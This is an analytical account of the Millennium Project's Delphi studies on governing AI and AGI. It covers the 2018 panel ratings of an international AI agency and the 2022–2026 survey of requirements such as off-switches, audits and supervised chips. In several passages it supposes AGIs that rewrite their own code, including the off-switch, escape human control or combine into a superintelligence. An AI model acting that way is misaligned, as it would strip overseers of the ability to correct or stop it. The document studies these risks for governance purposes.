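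The scenarios probably explain why a study of jobs led to this proposal. They made the future of work depend on general AI and on whether people could control it, so workshop participants who took them seriously had to think about control. In the second scenario, retraining truck drivers would not help much. The proposal differs from the third scenario, in which companies cooperate well enough to avoid international regulation.

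The Millennium Project's *Results from the Real-Time Delphi on government actions to address issues* (2018) gives the ratings of the government panel, which had 121 members from 43 countries. On a scale from 1 to 10, the panel gave the AI proposal an average of 6.72 for effectiveness, tenth of the 22 proposals, and 5.62 for feasibility, nineteenth of the 22. It rated a national agency for technology forecasting the most effective, at 7.12.

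The panelists made most of the arguments that people still make about such a body. Supporters asked what the world would look like without nuclear standards. Opponents replied that computer programs are not dangerous industrial plants, that AI research is much easier to start than a nuclear program, and that countries could join and then hide their projects. Others doubted that anyone could write a lasting definition of general AI. One panelist preferred the World Trade Organization as a model because the IAEA cannot enforce its rules, and another thought it might take "a Hiroshima-scale AI disaster" to make governments cooperate.

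The point about easy entry has become weaker for training the most capable models, which now takes enormous data centers that are hard to hide. It's still strong for using AI, since anyone can copy a model whose weights are public.

### What an average rating can support

The ranks are less informative than they look. Twelve of the 22 actions, including this one, have effectiveness ratings between 6.58 and 6.86. The project did not publish how widely individual ratings varied, but a standard deviation of about 2 points would be normal on such a scale. Even if the panel had been a random sample, which it wasn't, the uncertainty of each average would then be roughly

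standard error = 2 ÷ √121 ≈ 0.18

A difference of a few hundredths therefore means nothing, and tenth place could easily have been sixth or fifteenth.

The gap of 1.1 points between effectiveness and feasibility is more reliable. A separate science panel rated a similar proposal, for standards and governance during the transition from narrow to general AI, at 7.08 for effectiveness and 5.83 for feasibility. Both panels thus found the idea fairly useful but doubted that governments would carry it out. Some people may have been on both panels, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

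As in the education survey of 2007, the average may also hide a split panel, and the comments suggest that it does.

The wording of the question matters more than any of this, because it asked how effective each action could be in improving "our long-range work-technology prospects by the year 2050". Someone who thought that an AI agency would do little for employment but might prevent a catastrophe could reasonably have given it a low score. The rating is therefore weak evidence either way about whether such an agency could keep general AI under control.

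The project also did not treat the proposal as a main result at the time. The 2019 summary lists the five most effective actions from each panel, 25 in all, and neither version of the AI proposal is among them. Guaranteed income, which ranked tenth of 19 on the business and labor panel, is not on the list either. The project returned to AI governance in 2022, this time as a separate subject.

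## State of the Future 20.0 and after, 2022 to 2026: how to govern artificial general intelligence

The project studied AGI in three phases. First it collected experts' views on the issues, then a panel rated possible regulations, and finally five authors wrote scenarios. The first two phases make up the third part of *State of the Future* 20.0, which came out in September 2024, seven years after the previous edition.

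### The gap and the new edition

The project's small staff had other work, which probably explains much of the gap. In those years the project finished Work/Technology 2050, consulted more than 250 doctors, public health professionals and economists on the course of COVID in the United States, and ran surveys on the UN and on AGI, according to The Millennium Project's *Overview*.

The new edition has more than twice as much text as the 2017 one. The print version, which The Millennium Project (2025) released the following May, runs to 582 pages. The Millennium Project's *State of the Future version 20.0* lists seven parts:

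1. the 15 Global Challenges, each with an overview, actions and regional notes;
2. the State of the Future Index, projected to 2035;
3. the governance of the transition to AGI;
4. a day in 2045, in a world that AGI has greatly improved;
5. five proposals for foresight at the UN;
6. World Futures Day, a yearly 24-hour online discussion that moves around the world;
7. robots in 2050, in government, at home, in bed, in the oceans and in space.

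Three of the seven are about future AI or robots. In 2017, general AI had filled about a page outside the chapter on work.

The index again trends upward. In its press release, The Millennium Project (2024) reports progress on poverty, education and infant mortality, but stagnation or setbacks on press freedom, corruption and organized crime.

The part on the UN comes from a 2022 Real-Time Delphi in which 189 people from 54 countries assessed five proposals by the Secretary-General. A participant describes the study in Mindplex's *The United Nations and our uncertain future* (2023). The panel liked all five proposals, and more than half of its members thought the most critical was a UN Futures Lab, which would study the future for all UN agencies.

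### Phase 1: what 55 experts thought

According to The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a steering committee read articles, conference proceedings and websites, wrote 22 questions and picked 55 "experts and thought leaders" from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Russia. The questions ranged from how AGI might arise to what enforcement powers a treaty would need. The experts could choose which questions to answer.

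The project's August 2026 press release describes this phase as interviews with 55 people, but in slides for a planning meeting, The Millennium Project (2023) counted about 25 interviews and another 30 people whose views it had "documented". Some experts sent written replies. For others, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, the staff used statements they found online. Such statements show what a person thinks about AI, but not whether that person accepts the premises of the project's questions.

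The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute paid for Phase 1. The institute, a non-profit, was then campaigning for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Two of its members, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, are among the 55 experts. The list isn't one-sided, though, and the experts disagreed about nearly everything that matters for a treaty.

Bart Selman of Cornell thought general AI was possible by 2025, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it might be a few years or perhaps a decade away. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected that finding the missing ideas would take at least ten years, and that making them work at the scale of AGI would take perhaps another ten. Lambert Hogenhout, who heads data analytics at the UN Secretariat, doubted that AGI would arrive at a definite moment, because people keep changing their definition of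 it as AI improves.

They also disagreed about the technical route to AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought that training models to predict the next piece of text could make them more intelligent than humans, while Yann LeCun of Meta wanted developers to abandon such generative models. An anonymous former OECD official said the route matters for regulation. If AGI requires a huge increase in scale, governments need to watch only a few AI companies, cloud providers and chip makers, but if better algorithms are enough, they have to police a very large number of developers.

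Opinions on international agreements ranged from hopeful to hostile. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, expected China to negotiate and pointed out that the nuclear powers had signed treaties during the Cold War. An anonymous member of the Russian Academy of Science thought serious global cooperation was impossible. David Kelley of AGI Lab wanted to remove all regulation of AI.

### Phase 2: 229, 299 or 335 people

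The project turned these views into a questionnaire, which was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Nodes recruited participants, and The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) also invited everyone who studied or worked on the subject.

Sources differ on the size of the panel. The most detailed account, The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question. The *Overview* also reports 229 people, but from 47 countries, presumably because it excludes those who signed in without answering any questions. The figure of 299 in the 2024 edition is almost certainly a misprint for 229.

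The project's later publications credit the assessment to 335 people from 65 countries. This must be the group that signed in, give or take three, and about a third of them assessed nothing. (The number of non-participants is also slightly wrong in the Phase 2 report, which gives 113 where its own figures leave 109.)

The 229 participants included Russell, but also many general futurists and consultants, two science fiction authors, and Glenn and Gordon, so the *Overview* overstates the group's expertise when it calls them all AGI experts. Europeans made up 39 percent and Africans 3 percent, and three-quarters of those who stated their gender were men.

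### The highest-rated regulations

The panel rated 41 requirements for nonmilitary AGI (rounded to 40 in the 2024 edition) on a scale that went up to 10. Each score below is the share of respondents who gave a 9 or a 10. The first five requirements listed are the highest-rated of the 41, and the other five are ways to enforce rules or design the agency.

| Requirement | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| AGI can't disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
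| AGI identifies itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| No unauthorized person or machine can operate or change it | 73% |
| People and automatic systems can turn it off if it breaks the rules | 70% |
| No subliminal or psychological manipulation of humans | 68% |
| Unscheduled inspections by authorized third parties | 47% |
| Power to intercept chips and electricity for serious repeat offenders | 38% |
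| UN governance software inside every AGI | 33% |
| Continuous auditing by software built into the AGI | 29% |
| Lessons from the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

The panel was thus much more enthusiastic about results than about ways to achieve them. Almost nobody objects to a working off-switch, but an agency that can't inspect, audit or cut off supplies can't find out whether one exists.

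The project's list of recommendations omits the percentages, so readers can't see this pattern there. Continuous auditing appears alongside the off-switch. The lessons from weapons treaties come first among the recommendations for the UN, although they were the lowest-rated of the 41 items.

Panelists also pointed out problems with some popular items. Turning off an AGI could be destructive if a hospital depends on it, and an attacker could misuse the off switch. Fifty-seven percent gave the top rating to requiring developers to prove safety before they get a license, but several panelists doubted that anyone knew what such a proof would look like. One suggested starting with a few clear prohibitions, such as bans on self-replication and advice on biological weapons, which seems more workable. Sixty percent wanted AGI to respect Asimov's three laws of robotics, a larger share than wanted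 inspections. One panelist noted that the laws are a plot device and that Asimov's own stories show how badly they work.

### Five models of global governance

The panel then rated how effective five arrangements would be. Between 179 and 190 people answered each question.

| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed body assisted by narrow AI | 50% | 30% | 20% |
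| UN AGI agency with other UN and trade bodies | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| Decentralized AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Powerful chips in supervised centers | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| UN agency with two divisions | 41% | 33% | 26% |

These percentages come from the published counts. The project's own figures for the top two are one percentage point higher because it added rounded numbers.

**Mixed body assisted by narrow AI.** Governments, companies, universities and non-profits would run the body together. Many narrow AI systems would each check one requirement and report continually to the people in charge and to national agencies. Panelists doubted that a narrow system could recognize a breach of an ethical principle. One panelist compared the human supervisors to a single person directing all the world's air traffic.

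A new UN agency would lead the governance of AGI and leave some functions to the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme. Critics called these institutions slow and political, and said international control had often failed even for land mines and chemical weapons, which inspectors can see.

**Decentralized AGI.** AGI would emerge from the interaction of many developers' systems, as on SingularityNET, a platform where AI programs exchange data and services. This is more a way of developing AGI than of governing it. "No ownership means no accountability," one panelist wrote. Another feared that governments and corporations would have far more powerful systems than everyone else. Several supporters thought AGI would develop this way anyway.

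**Supervised chips.** Countries would put the most powerful AI chips into a limited number of computing centers under international supervision, and a treaty would give all members equal access. Panelists objected that companies would lose their profits, governments would have to give up military advantages, and the centers would be a very attractive target for hackers. One argued that anyone with a good gaming computer can develop AI, though this is true only of small models.

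A UN agency would have two divisions, one for narrow AI, including the most advanced current models, and one for AGI. Panelists expected constant disputes over which division a system belonged in, since the boundary between narrow AI and AGI keeps moving.

The order of the five proposals means little, because only nine points separate the first from the last and, in most cases, nearly a third of the answers were 50/50. But the chip proposal had by far the most opponents, although it is the only one of the five based on something inspectors can count.

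The project asked how effective these models would be but did not ask separately how feasible they would be. In 2018 it had asked a panel to rate both for an AI agency modeled on the one for nuclear energy, and the panel rated feasibility more than a point lower than effectiveness.

Some panelists made more concrete suggestions. One favored a system like civil aviation's, in which each country licenses pilots, mechanics and parts and the UN coordinates the rules. Another preferred one like the drug industry's, in which companies must test their products and regulators can revoke a license when side effects appear. A third suggested giving developers who agree to monitoring early access to the best chips, so that they have a reason not to work in secret.

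### The argument for acting before AGI exists

The case for global rules, which The Millennium Project summarizes at the front of the 2024 edition and develops in the Phase 2 report, has six steps:

1. AGI could arrive within this decade.
2. Governments and companies are racing to build it, which tempts them to neglect safety, and so far nothing stops them.
3. Thousands of unregulated AGIs could rewrite their own code, compete and form alliances, and superintelligence could emerge from their interactions.
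4. People may not be able to control superintelligence directly, but they can set the conditions under which AGI begins, and these are likely to shape what follows.
5. Rules in one country are not enough if others build dangerous systems. States should therefore license AGI, and a UN agency should certify their licensing procedures.
6. Such a system takes years to negotiate and build, so the work has to start before AGI exists.

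The third step has the least support. The project doesn't explain how many AGIs would together produce a superintelligence, or why this is more likely than one company building it deliberately. But the case for rules doesn't depend on this step, since a single AGI that escaped human control would be reason enough for them.

The fourth step is more of a problem because an AGI that can rewrite its own code may also rewrite the conditions it started with, including the off-switch. Human supervision of self-improvement would address this directly, but only 41 percent of the panel rated that requirement 9 or 10.

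The last step may take too long. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Glenn estimated in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* that a treaty and a governance system could take ten, twenty or more years. If AGI is only a few years away, they will come too late. The former OECD official in Phase 1 had a more practical plan: start with US law, add an agreement with China, and bring in other countries as they develop advanced AI. This would leave gaps, but it could cover the leading developers much sooner.

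### Replies to the argument

Several of the experts were less worried than the project. Juan Del Ser of Tecnalia, a Spanish research center, thought AGI in the strict sense was still far off. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford expected it relatively soon but thought people would have time to adapt. Ben Goertzel, who runs SingularityNET and is trying to build AGI, thought the biggest safety factor was that most researchers want the best for humanity. They probably do, but they also need to know how to control what they build.

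A Phase 2 panelist argued that no global governance model could work until AGI was a mature technology with known dangers. Waiting is sensible for most technologies, as it was with aviation, where regulators learned a lot from early crashes. But it fails if the first serious accident cannot be undone, and Hassabis warned in Phase 1 that unintended consequences may not be fixable afterwards. How much someone wants to regulate in advance depends mostly on how likely they think such an accident is.

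Other critics accepted the danger but doubted that a global body could do anything about it. Hogenhout, who would like such an agency, gave three reasons it would be harder to set up than the International Atomic Energy Agency was. Atomic bombs already existed when governments created that agency, whereas nobody knows what AI will be able to do in five or ten years. AI is also easier to develop, as panelists had pointed out in 2018, because researchers publish their methods and many people can get the hardware. Finally, there is no clear line between peaceful and dangerous AI.

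Phase 2 panelists added that the UN had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. This is only partly fair, since many more countries could have built them than the nine that have them. Still, a treaty that mostly works would be much less adequate for AGI than for nuclear weapons, because AGI could copy itself.

The objection about armies is harder to answer because the panel assessed rules only for nonmilitary AGI. One member predicted that AGI would emerge first from unregulated military research, in which case a civilian licensing system would not cover the developers who built it.

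### "Just three years"

In its September 2024 press release, the project warned that "we may have just three years to get it right". In the executive summary, it was less specific, writing that AGI could arrive within the decade and that many AGI experts believe it could exist within a few years.

The project's estimates of the time left until AGI had been getting shorter. In the paper written soon after ChatGPT appeared, Glenn thought AGI would probably take ten more years. The Phase 1 report gives "less than ten years", and by April 2024 the project was writing that many experts, without saying how many, believed AGI was three to five years away. Neither the 22 questions nor the Phase 2 survey asked for a date, so the three years are the project's reading of the debate and not a result of its Delphi.

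The three years end in September 2027. Some people were already saying in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and under the project's definition they have a case, because AI agents now write software and work on unfamiliar problems for hours without help. If they are right, AGI arrived before the three years were up. There is still no agreed international framework for AGI, as The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* acknowledges.

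The project has not been consistent about how advanced AI already is. Di Berardo (2026) reports in *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* that Glenn argued in a July interview that there were already signs of emerging superintelligence. In its August press release, the project still described the present technology as "today's narrow AI". The project defines superintelligence as a further stage of AGI, so it is hard to see how both statements could be true.

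### Reviews and later publications

The known reviews of the 2024 edition come from the futures field, some from people close to the project. Kastrinos (2025) reviewed it in *Futures & Foresight Science* under the title *State of the Future 20.0*. A Nikolaos Kastrinos is listed among the Phase 2 participants, and if this is the same person, the reviewer had contributed to the study. The Millennium Project (2025) announced another review in *Human Futures*, in an issue that also had several articles by members of the project's network. South Asia Foresight Network's *State of the Future 20.0* is a favorable commentary from one of the project's own regional networks. AI researchers and arms-control lawyers would be better placed to judge the part on AGI.

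The study led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former presidents of the assembly, to ask Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. Bengio, Russell and Tallinn, who were among the 55 experts of Phase 1, joined the panel in a personal capacity. Its members' reputations give the panel's report authority, but because of this overlap it isn't independent confirmation of Phase 1.

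In August 2025, the academic publisher De Gruyter released the first two phases as a book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2025). The book added conclusions and reprinted "If Humans Were Free", the optimistic scenario from the study of work.

The Millennium Project (2026) released Phase 3, *Future AI–AGI: Issues, Governance, Scenarios*, on 15 August 2026. The 169-page report combines the earlier phases with five scenarios for 2035, which range from failure to success. Goertzel and Glenn each wrote one. The others are by Mariana Todorova, who represents Bulgaria on AI at UNESCO, and the futurists David Wood and Jose Cordeiro. Goertzel's platform was the example in one of the five governance models, so at least one author has a stake in which model is adopted.

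The project has begun its next study, on how AGI could strengthen "social coherence" by 2035 instead of weakening it. *Deadline extended* (Di Berardo, 2026) describes a coherent world as one where people share enough of a common narrative to feel part of the same humanity, without having to be alike. The Real-Time Delphi is open until 31 December 2026, and people who want to take part send Glenn a paragraph about their work. The project will then write scenarios, have its Nodes discuss them in national workshops, and ask new panels to rate the resulting strategies. Work/Technology 2050 followed the same sequence and took several years.

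The project does not appear to have announced a 21st edition of *State of the Future*. Version 20.0 is still the newest listed in The Millennium Project's *Publications*, and in November 2026 the project was presenting a Spanish edition at a book fair in Monterrey.
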